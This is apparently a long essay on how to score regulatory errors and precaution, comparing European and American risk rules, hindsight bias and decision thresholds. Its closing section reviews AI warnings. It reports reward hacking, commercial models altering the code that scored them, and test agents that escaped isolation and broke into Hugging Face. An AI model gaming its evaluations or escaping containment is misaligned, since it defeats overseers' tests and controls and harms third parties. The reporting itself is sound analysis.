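The solvent's unweighted scores add up to zero, so its average over the 35 years is the same as that of a risk nobody ever regulated. A long-run average can hide a complete reversal in which side is more precautionary, so the researchers also looked at the scores year by year. The weighted average is +0.19 because the researchers have more confidence in the evidence for the European lead than in the evidence for the American lead.

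In this study, "Europe" combines European Union rules with those of the strictest national government. The researchers likewise counted an American state's rules if they were stricter than the federal government's. This method favours Europe when one country acts alone. Sweden banned CFC aerosols at about the same time as the United States, so Europe would also count as having a ban. But Fabry and Garbasso report that American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45 per cent between 1974 and 1985, while European consumption rose by 10 per cent.

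### A small shift towards Europe

Hammitt and colleagues found no significant difference between Europe and the United States over the whole period. The average score was +0.04 with confidence weights and −0.02 without them. The United States was stricter on recreation and on alcohol, tobacco and drugs, the only two of the 17 types of risk for which the difference was statistically significant on both measures. With so many comparisons, one significant result could easily arise by chance.

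Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average moved towards Europe by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. The larger shift is equivalent to six of the 100 risks going from being regulated more strictly in the United States to more strictly in Europe, with the rest unchanged. The weighted shift was greatest for risks to wildlife and ecosystems, at 0.19.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
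|---|---|
| Tied throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards Europe | 21 |
| Moved towards the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe were full reversals of the kind Vogel describes. In the other 16, Europe either caught up with the United States or became more precautionary after the two had been level. If each of the 35 risks that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 30 per cent of the time. The sample is therefore compatible with either a modest shift towards Europe or no general shift.

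The researchers' judgement added to the uncertainty. Two of them scored every risk separately before agreeing on a final score, and one researcher's scores averaged about 0.1 higher than the other's, roughly the size of the shift they were measuring. Both still found the same slight shift towards greater relative precaution in Europe after 1990. The American team could also find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which may have made the United States look stricter in the 1970s than it was and exaggerated the later shift.

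### The effect of ties and overlapping risks

Hammitt and colleagues scored a tie by default when they found no information, when a risk was too broad to compare, or when Europe and the United States used different kinds of rules. For example, the United States allowed only one breach a year of its limit for ozone in city air, while the European Union set a stricter limit but allowed 26 breaches. Nobody could tell which standard was tougher without knowing how ozone levels varied from day to day.

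These default ties pull the averages towards zero, so they make Europe and the United States look more alike than they were. Leaving out the 12 risks on which the researchers found no regulations makes only a small difference. It reduces the number of permanent ties from 33 to 21 and increases the unweighted shift from 0.12 to about 0.14. The remaining ties are harder to correct for, because some come from rules that were equally strict and others from rules that the researchers could not compare. The study is good evidence against a large general shift, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

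The 100 risks also overlap. In the table that Fabry and Garbasso reprint, four entries are about genetic engineering, and all four score +0.29. Roller coasters, amusement park rides and amusement parks are separate entries, each scoring −0.26. The sample therefore contains fewer than 100 independent comparisons, and the real margin of error is wider than the published one. A risk that scholars had described in many ways also had more chances of being drawn, so the sample partly reflects how scholars name risks. The list of 88 alleged false positives had a similar problem with dioxin.

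### Case studies in The Reality of Precaution

Brendon Swedlow and other members of the team reanalysed the 100 risks in a 2009 article and in a chapter of *The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two European colleagues. The chapter reached the same main conclusion, but because it used the same sample, it is more a check on the analysis than further evidence for the finding.

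The book's case studies provide more independent evidence. They found that Europe had been stricter since 1990 on genetically modified food, hormones in beef, toxic chemicals and climate change, as Vogel had also found. But they found that the United States had been stricter on tobacco, fine particles in the air, terrorism and mad cow disease. The United States banned imports of British beef before the European Union did and kept the ban much longer. It also turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had yet shown that blood could transmit the human form of the disease.

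Sometimes each side was stricter about a different part of the same problem. European governments pressed for precaution against dumping waste at sea, while the United States was more careful about overfishing. Europe did more to limit carbon dioxide from vehicles, and the United States did more to limit soot and nitrogen oxides. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars but usually more of these other pollutants. Fabry and Garbasso report that diesel's share of new car sales in the European Union grew from 28 per cent in 2000 to over 52 per cent in 2010, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States. An overall score for "cars" would not show this risk-risk trade-off.

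The editors chose the topics for these case studies, so the studies do not show which side was stricter on average. As they show, someone could easily write a persuasive book about American precaution by choosing tobacco, blood and fine particles instead of beef, crops and chemicals.

### The 2013 dispute over equal weighting

In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published five reviews of Vogel's book and *The Reality of Precaution*, with replies from both sides. One reviewer, Adam Burgess, accepted that Wiener's team had better evidence but was still inclined to side with Vogel. He thought the team had focused on details and missed the overall pattern. He and Vogel both suggested that the sample would show a larger shift towards Europe if important risks counted for more than trivial ones.

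The objection has some force. The study gave sake the same weight as smoking. It also recorded only which side was stricter, not by how much, so a slightly lower limit counted the same as a total ban.

In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied that the United States had been stricter since 1990 on the most important risks, tobacco and fine particles, which do more damage to health than any others in either book. They also argued that, for Vogel's claim to hold, the 5 or 6 per cent of risks on which Europe had become relatively stricter would have to be many times more important than all the others.

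The point about tobacco and fine particles is strong, but the argument about the 5 or 6 per cent is mistaken, because 5 per cent is the share of full reversals and 21 per cent of the risks moved at least some way towards Europe. When every risk counts equally, the net shift is 0.11 towards Europe. Tripling the weight of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe would raise it to about 0.44, while tripling the weight of the 14 that moved towards the United States instead would produce a shift of about 0.15 towards the United States. Modest differences in importance could therefore change the result in either direction, and neither side had weighted the sample.

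Any weighting also depends on what "important" means. Vogel measures importance by a risk's cost, its political salience or the size of the harm. Weighting by deaths makes tobacco dominate the comparison. Political salience is a poor measure here. A risk can become prominent because Europe and the United States regulate it differently, so choosing prominent risks favors finding disagreement. Hormones in beef, for example, were famous largely because the two sides took their dispute over them to the World Trade Organization.

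Vogel also replied that his book covered only risks caused largely by business, and so left out the American rule on blood donors. Wiener and colleagues objected that hospitals and blood banks are businesses too. They estimated that business had caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five full reversals were among those 80, so counting only business-caused risks raised the share of full reversals only from 5 to 6 per cent. The classification was preliminary, but it makes the book's narrower scope an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

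The timing of one of Vogel's three causes is also doubtful. The United States began requiring economic assessments of new regulations under Presidents Carter and Reagan, at least a decade before the supposed turning point. The European Union introduced its own in 2001, when it should have been moving away from them according to Vogel's account.

Vogel is right about many of the products he discusses, but as Wiener's team points out, those products do not represent regulation as a whole. The scores end in 2004, two years before the European Union adopted REACH, its main law on industrial chemicals, so they cannot show whether the small shift of the 1990s later became a large one.

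### What relative precaution leaves out

A positive score means that European rules were stricter, but it doesn't measure whether they were better. When American regulators turned away blood donors who had lived in Britain, they had no proof that blood could carry variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In 2004 British researchers reported a probable case of transmission by transfusion, evidence that the danger was real. No comparable evidence has appeared that the hormones Europe banned in beef production harm people who eat the meat. The scoring method would still treat the American blood rule and the European hormone ban as equal and opposite.

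Hammitt and colleagues also did not try to record when people first became aware of each risk. Their data can show that one side acted ten years before the other, but not whether it acted two years or fifty years after the first credible warning. If both sides ignored a hazard for decades, the study scores it as a tie. Europe and the United States would have tied on asbestos for most of the early twentieth century if the scores had gone back that far.

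The study also dates each rule from when a government enacted it, whether or not anyone enforced it. Britain would have received full credit for its 1931 asbestos rules, which it hardly enforced.

Strictness is also an imperfect measure of precaution. Scientists have long known that drunk drivers kill people, so a tough drink-driving law is prevention by David Gee's definition, yet drink-driving has the highest European score in the sample. Morag-Levine makes a related criticism of both books. She argues that the transatlantic disputes were mostly about whether the law lets officials regulate while the science is uncertain, and that American judges give them less freedom to. Two governments could have equally strict rules on average even if one needed much stronger evidence before adopting them.

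### How random sampling could measure errors

Researchers could adapt this sampling method to estimate how often governments make each kind of error. They would have to choose risks without knowing how those risks turned out, for example by using only lists published before 1985. Mazur's 31 warnings came from such a list, but a random draw from many kinds of lists would also include warnings that never reached the news.

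The entries would need to be more specific than those in the 2005 study, which included "sleep" and "childbearing". Each would have to be a claim that later evidence can support or refute, such as "formaldehyde causes cancer in factory workers". One group of researchers would record the first credible warning and the first effective restriction for each claim. A second group, who did not know what governments had done, would judge from later evidence whether the harm was real, absent or unresolved. This separation would prevent government decisions from influencing judgments about the science, as they sometimes did in Mazur's study.

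Combining the two sets of findings would fill in all four cells of the table of errors. Researchers could then calculate the share of real hazards that governments had neglected and the share of harmless products they had restricted. The case histories and critics' catalogues cannot provide either figure.

If regulatory false positives made up about 5 per cent of the listed risks, such a study would need about 450 cases to estimate that share to within two percentage points. Hammitt and colleagues took about two years to compile their list and score 100 risks, and they did not have to judge whether any of the harms were real. In 2013 members of the team were studying a random sample of 30 risks in more depth, which is enough to try out the method but too few to measure a rare error.

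Even a large sample would miss some errors, because lists contain only risks that somebody has already thought of. A list from 1970 would not have included CFC damage to the ozone layer. Many cases would also remain unresolved, but researchers could still report the highest and lowest possible error rates by assuming first that all the unresolved harms were real and then that none were.

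## Why the balance of errors is hard to score

Defenders of precaution can list many hazards that governments neglected, and critics can list restrictions that protected nobody. Both lists can be accurate, even for the same regulator, as a hypothetical example shows.

### Two hundred suspected hazards

Suppose a regulator receives warnings about 200 products, of which 20 are dangerous. It restricts 80 per cent of the dangerous products in time, but also restricts 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

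| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted** | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| **Left alone** | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A historian who starts from disasters will find the 4 dangerous products that the regulator left alone, and may conclude that governments ignore warnings. A critic who collects unfounded scares will find the 36 needless rules, and may conclude that governments panic. Every case in both collections is genuine, but each was chosen because of how it ended. This is selection on the outcome, and it makes it impossible to estimate from either collection how often cases end that way. In the full set one warning in ten was right, compared with all of the historian's and none of the critic's. Both collections also leave out the regulator's 160 correct decisions. The critic may even mistake some of the 16 justified rules for needless ones, because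 the harm they prevented never appeared (the prevention paradox).

The regulator judges both dangerous and harmless products correctly 80 per cent of the time, but 69 per cent of its rules are needless because harmless products outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. If half of the 200 products were dangerous, the same regulator would make 80 justified rules and 20 needless ones. The share of needless rules therefore depends on both the regulator's judgement and the proportion of warnings that are true.

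### The action threshold

Counting 36 errors of one kind and 4 of the other doesn't show which kind did more damage. Let F be the cost of a needless rule, and let N be the cost of missing a real hazard, compared with restricting it in time. If the probability that a product is dangerous is p, a regulator who restricts it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and one who leaves it alone has an expected loss of pN. Restricting is better when

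(1 − p)F < pN, which rearranges to p > F/(F + N).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It matches the simpler version used for PCBs and DES, which is the benefit people give up divided by the size of the harm. People also give up the benefit F when a rule targets a real hazard, so N is the harm minus F, and F + N is the harm.

If N is 20 times F, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. The 4 misses then do 80F of damage, more than twice the 36F from the 36 needless rules. If N is only 5 times F, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, and the misses do 20F of damage, less than the needless rules do. The two totals are equal when N is 9 times F.

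Whether a regulator should be more or less cautious depends on how many errors of each kind the change would add or prevent. These totals alone therefore don't show that the regulator should be more cautious in the first case and less cautious in the second. Suppose a more cautious regulator catches 19 of the 20 dangerous products but makes 72 needless rules.

| Policy | Total cost if N = 5F | Total cost if N = 20F |
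|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | 100F | 400F |
| Restrict everything | 180F | 180F |
| The original regulator | 56F | 116F |
| The more cautious regulator | 77F | 92F |

The extra caution catches 3 more hazards but adds 36 needless rules, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed hazard (N) is more than 12 times the harm from a needless rule (F). When N is 10 times F, missed hazards do more total harm than needless rules, but this extra caution would still make things worse.

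### Page's analysis of toxic chemicals

The economist Talbot Page applied this reasoning to toxic chemicals in 1978. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the National Academies Press, explains that he wanted regulators to balance the expected costs of both kinds of error rather than try to avoid only one. He thought many environmental risks combine modest benefits with potentially catastrophic harm, and that regulators should act on these when there is "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety, without waiting until harm is more likely than not. The rule suits food colourings and CFC propellants, which people can easily give up or replace.

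Page's conclusion depends on more than a large gap between N and F. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, caution is generally protective only if it doesn't use up resources needed elsewhere and if removing the suspected hazard doesn't create significant new risks. Germany's closure of its reactors failed the second condition, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

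The two-by-two table also often makes errors look larger than they are. Regulators usually set a limit on exposure rather than choosing between a ban and no action. At the best limit, the cost of tightening it slightly equals the health benefit, so *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that a small error in either direction causes little loss. Halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter. According to the chapter, however, this may not apply to biotechnology or climate change.

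More testing doesn't always change the decision. Page (1981), in *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, stressed that toxicity tests typically have low statistical power, so they often miss real effects. Suppose a chemical has a 10 per cent chance of being a carcinogen and that, if it is one, it causes tumours in one exposed animal in 100. Even if the chemical is dangerous, a test on 50 animals has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no tumours. A clean result would therefore reduce the probability of danger only from 10 to about 6 per cent. If N is 20 times F, that is still above the threshold, so the regulator should restrict the chemical whatever the test finds. If N is 5 times F, the test is useful, because a tumour would justify a restriction that the regulator would not otherwise make. Page argued that officials can therefore sometimes find a risk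 unreasonable on highly incomplete information.

### Hindsight bias

To judge a past decision, a historian has to estimate how likely the harm looked at the time. People who know the harm occurred tend to overestimate this. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) found this effect in an experiment with 76 Stanford students.

The students heard recorded evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. Ice or debris might collect under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. Hiring one would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so an operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and the river had flooded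 a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. The judge also warned 25 of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes. This made almost no difference. Of those 25, 14 found against the city, compared with 15 of the 26 who were not warned.

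This was a small experiment, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment on hindsight have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms and may well share the same data. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people misremembered their own predictions as closer to what happened, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. Their memory errors are a good reason to trust records written at the time more than recollections from decades later.

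Some adjustment of a risk estimate after the event is reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review article, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose the drawbridge was equally likely to be a safe design, with a 5 per cent risk of flooding each winter, or a poor one, with a 20 per cent risk. The estimated risk before the first winter is the average, 12.5 per cent. A flood that winter makes the poor design four times as likely as the safe one, which raises the estimate to 17 per cent. The new estimate is better, but the city could not have used it when it decided.

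People also judge decisions by their results even when they don't misjudge the odds. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls this outcome bias and describes it as a tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. Outcome bias can also make precautions look foolish. The 1976 swine flu programme would have a very different reputation if the pandemic had come, although officials would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

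### Warnings that nobody followed up

People would soon forget most of the 144 harmless products that the invented regulator left alone. If historians remembered all 4 neglected hazards but only 12 of the harmless products, a dismissed warning would seem to have a 25 per cent chance of being right, when the true figure is under 3 per cent.

Drug safety provides an unusually good record of forgotten warnings. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to national databases, and researchers search these for reactions reported more often than expected with a particular drug. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, collected 56 suspected reactions, involving 24 drugs, that other researchers had found this way. The studies reporting these reactions had a median of seven citations, but Loke and colleagues found no study that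 had tested any of the 56 reactions in detail.

Companies or regulators may have investigated some of these warnings privately, and the newest were only a few years old. But until someone tests a warning, nobody can say whether ignoring it was an error. Studies also cannot include warnings that no one recorded, such as a factory worker's spoken complaint.

### Disputes over when a case is closed

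Researchers need much more evidence to show that a product is safe than to show that it causes an unusual harm. Eight patients were enough to reveal the link between DES and a rare cancer. By contrast, if a study of n people finds no cases of a disease, the risk could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To rule out a risk of one in 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 exposed people and find no cases.

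Needless rules are therefore more likely than neglected disasters to remain unresolved. Suppose later research settles all 4 of the invented regulator's misses but proves the product safe for only 12 of its 36 needless rules. If N is 5 times F, the misses appear to do more damage, at 20F against 12F for the proven needless rules, even though all 36 needless rules together do 36F of damage.

Cox made a related objection to the study of 88 alleged false positives, arguing that its criteria could count an unproven risk as a "real" one. Relaxing the standard for calling a product safe would classify more cases as false positives, but some of those products would be harmful. In 1930, for example, asbestos would have passed such a test if judged only by workers with under four years' service.

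### Partial action, late action and unknown alternatives

Suppose a product would do harm at a steady rate for 40 years, and a restriction prevents 80 per cent of the remaining harm. A restriction adopted after 10 years would prevent 60 per cent of the total harm, while one adopted after 30 years would prevent only 20 per cent. Both count as false negatives, although the first prevents three times as much harm. Britain adopted its 1931 asbestos rules soon after the first strong evidence, but they covered only part of the industry, so they don't fit any one cell of the table.

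The harm from a mistake also depends on what the regulator does. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, gives the example of a government that overestimates the risk of a flood. It could respond by improving its evacuation plans, building dams or moving people out of the area. An unnecessary evacuation plan wastes some money, but people who are resettled unnecessarily lose their homes. F therefore has no single value for "flooding", "asbestos" or "nuclear power".

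Estimating F and N also requires guessing what would have happened if regulators had decided differently. The upper estimate of deaths from the delay in regulating benzene was about sixteen times the lower one. If N were equally uncertain in the invented example, ranging from 2F to 32F, the 4 misses would do between 8F and 128F of damage. The needless rules did 36F, so we could not tell from the data which kind of error did more damage.

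F is hard to estimate too. MacGillivray complains that philosophers often treat needless regulation as merely an expense for industry. It can also use up public money that would have saved lives elsewhere or, more controversially, make people poorer and therefore less healthy. The winter deaths after Japan closed its reactors are a more direct example of harm that an industry's compliance costs don't include.

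### A few very large harms

So far, all real hazards in the example have been equally harmful. Suppose instead that missing one of the 20 would cost 1,000F, while missing any of the other 19 would cost 5F. The regulator still misses 4 at random. There is an 80 per cent chance that it catches the large hazard, and then the misses cost 20F, less than the needless rules. There is a 20 per cent chance that it misses the large hazard, and then the misses cost 1,015F. The average cost of the misses is 219F, about six times the cost of the needless rules, yet the regulator would appear too cautious in four out of five historical records.

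Real harms vary just as much in size. The Dutch study of asbestos attributed some 34,000 victims to delay in the Netherlands alone, while even the highest estimate for the American delay over benzene was 490 leukaemia deaths. Excessive caution can also do very large harm. Gieringer's estimate that slow drug approval causes at least 21,000 American deaths per decade is disputed, but even a fraction of that number would outweigh most of the cases in critics' catalogues.

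Page described many toxic chemicals as "zero-infinity" dilemmas, which combine a very small probability with enormous harm. If a missed hazard would do a million times as much harm as a needless rule, the action threshold is a probability of about one in a million, but nobody can tell whether a suspected hazard has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. MacGillivray accepts that precautionary rules of thumb may be useful when the harm from doing too little is likely to far exceed the harm from doing too much, as with tsunami warnings. He also suggests introducing measures in stages, so that governments can adapt as conditions change. Staged measures work badly, however, when the harm is already irreversible by the time anyone can measure it.

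Page added that a complete definition of unreasonable risk would include fairness as well as expected cost. The sum of F and N doesn't show who bears the losses. A rule that costs shareholders a dollar and saves asbestos workers a dollar has a net value of zero, but few people would consider it pointless.

### Should scientists weigh the cost of errors?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

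Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. In the invented example, a scientist could report a 10 per cent chance of danger. A regulator who thinks N is 20 times F would restrict the product, and one who thinks it is 5 times F would not. If the scientist reported "no hazard" because 10 per cent seemed too low to mention, the first regulator would wrongly leave the product unrestricted.

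Heather Douglas answered that scientists make many choices before they reach a probability. Her best-known example comes from research on dioxin, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Pathologists have to classify even the doubtful slides. Douglas argues that they should consider the consequences of error when they do, because missing a tumour could expose people to a carcinogen and recording one that isn't there could lead to needless regulation.

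MacGillivray thinks this is too much to expect of scientists. They would have to foresee the effects of every small choice on every possible policy, even though other people may later use their findings for different decisions. He also doubts that scientists have the authority to decide which consequences society should prefer. He wants them to aim only at accuracy, repeat the analysis with different models and assumptions, and give the full range of results to decision-makers, who can weigh the consequences openly.

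His approach avoids counting caution twice. Suppose a scientist triples an estimate of 2 per cent to be safe, and the regulator's threshold is 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. The regulator will see 6 per cent and act, perhaps without ever learning that the best estimate was well below the threshold.

MacGillivray makes the better case about what scientists should report, but he doesn't fully answer Douglas. He concedes that formally analysing every uncertainty takes time and money, and that assessors can rarely do it completely. When they can't, somebody still has to classify the doubtful slide. Agencies often settle such choices in advance with standard rules, which is more transparent than leaving them to each pathologist. But, as MacGillivray recognises, the agency then has to weigh the errors when it writes the rule.

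People who count regulatory errors also have to choose which mistakes they are more willing to make. Hansen and Tickner made that choice by using a 67 per cent standard for declaring a risk absent. If they had published a probability for each case, readers could have applied their own standard.

### A study that would avoid these faults

A better study would draw its risks at random, as Hammitt and colleagues did, and keep the people who judge the science apart from those who record what governments did. Its researchers would also take six further steps:

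1. **Find the forgotten warnings.** Two teams search separately through records made before anyone knew the outcome, including factory inspections and drug-reaction reports. If one finds 100 warnings, the other finds 80 and they have 40 in common, the total is probably about 200, because the second team found 40 per cent of the first team's warnings. This works only if the searches are independent, and it can't detect warnings that nobody wrote down.
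2. **Hide the outcome.** Assessors read only the evidence available at the time, without the product's name, and estimate the probability of harm. Since a warning about hindsight made no difference in the drawbridge experiment, withholding the outcome is safer than asking people to ignore it. Assessors will still recognise famous cases, so most of the sample should be obscure.
3. **Keep the doubtful cases.** The people who judge the science from later evidence report a probability that each harm was real, so a case at 50 per cent counts as half a real hazard instead of dropping out as unresolved.
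4. **Measure how much each restriction achieved.** The researchers record its date, coverage and enforcement, and estimate the share of the harm it prevented.
5. **Fix the alternatives in advance.** Before calculating any costs, they specify several plausible accounts of what would have happened otherwise. They include deaths and illness in F as well as in N.
6. **Publish more than one total.** They report results for several ratios of N to F, with and without the largest harms.

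The second step would also distinguish bad decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly. If the evidence at the time implied an 8 per cent chance of harm and N was 20 times F, restricting the product was right even if it later proved harmless. Researchers could then check the assessors' estimates. If these were accurate, about one in ten of the warnings rated at 10 per cent should prove true.

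Even a study like this would reveal little about the rarest disasters. If one warning in 1,000 concerns a catastrophe, a random sample of 450 warnings has a 64 per cent chance of containing none.

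## Warnings about AI so far and what was done about them

Researchers can still do a study that records warnings about artificial intelligence before anyone knows the outcome, because most of the warnings are less than ten years old. Of the best-known warnings, those about fake news and elections looked exaggerated by December 2026, those about biological weapons were still unresolved, and those about systems that cheat to get a high score had partly come true.

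### GPT-2 and automated fake news

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to continue any passage it is given). OpenAI warned that people could use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

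The staged release probably did not prevent much harm. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size in August 2019, so anyone who wanted to flood the internet with machine-written news could have started then. No such flood followed, even after OpenAI ended the precaution by releasing the original model, so the prevention paradox mostly does not apply here.

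OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full model was reasonable, though some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. Other scientists had to wait nine months for the full model, but a company can't recall a model after publishing it. The warning was wrong mainly about timing. Much better models later made this kind of writing cheap to produce, and by the end of 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 1,000 sites filled largely with AI-generated articles.

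### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI-generated content and the billions of people due to vote. That same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

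Regulators and companies responded quickly. In February the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million. Twenty technology companies signed an agreement in Munich to detect and label deceptive election content.

Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that viral AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes had changed the result of the British general election or of the European Parliament and French elections. They counted 16 viral cases in the British election and 11 in the other elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate speeches.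 Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

These studies counted content that had become public, so they could have missed private messages, and they did not measure how individual voters reacted. They are good evidence against the fear that fake videos would decide major elections, but weaker evidence against small effects in close races. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote in December 2024 over suspected manipulation, but the allegations mainly concerned coordinated social media accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. The warning was a false alarm for 2024, but that outcome is weak evidence about elections held with better models.

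### Help for novices in making biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that without safeguards, AI systems could within two to three years enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. The timing was unusually clear for a warning of this kind. The three years ended in July 2026 with no publicly reported attack. But Amodei was predicting what people would be able to do, and three years without an attack is weak evidence about that, because such attacks are rare.

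Anthropic added safeguards before it was clear whether its AI models could help people obtain biological weapons. In 2024 it gave some volunteers access to its Claude model for basic biology procedures and found no evidence that it helped them. In a later test, volunteers had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its normal protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who had only the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic released that model in May 2025 with stricter protections, including software that screens requests and answers, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training obtain such a weapon.

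A randomised trial that summer tested laboratory work itself, for which a written plan is a poor substitute. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together these modelled how a virus is produced, using a harmless one as a stand-in. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

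| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but treating that as proof that the models didn't help would be the mistake Bradford Hill complained about. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

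The researchers pooled all the tasks in a model devised after the trial and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

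Tests done on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

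One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, the trial underestimates what a novice could do now. Finding out would take a new trial, and the only published one of this size used models that were more than a year old by December 2026.

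Meanwhile the precautions have increased. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are expanding their biological testing and vetting users who want access to advanced capabilities. In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the policy "tempered praise", according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire. The DNA rules make an attack harder whether or not AI models help the attacker.

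Screening requests will block some legitimate biologists' questions, because the knowledge needed to make a weapon overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine. That harm is small compared with the harm from even one successful attack, so even a low probability of an attack justifies screening. The trial did not bring the probability anywhere near low enough to justify removing the safeguards.

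### Systems that pursue a score

The warning that has held up best is about "reward hacking". In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, who were thinking about robots and video games, described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for success, and a system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The paper also raised the possibility that a system would tamper with the mechanism that calculates its reward.

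In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

Developers studied the problem for years, and OpenAI invested in finding and correcting such behaviour, but it persisted as models improved. By 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had caught commercial models altering the code that measured their performance. Until then the damage had affected only test results.

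### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. It also left out many of the safeguards it uses in public products. The agents got around the isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

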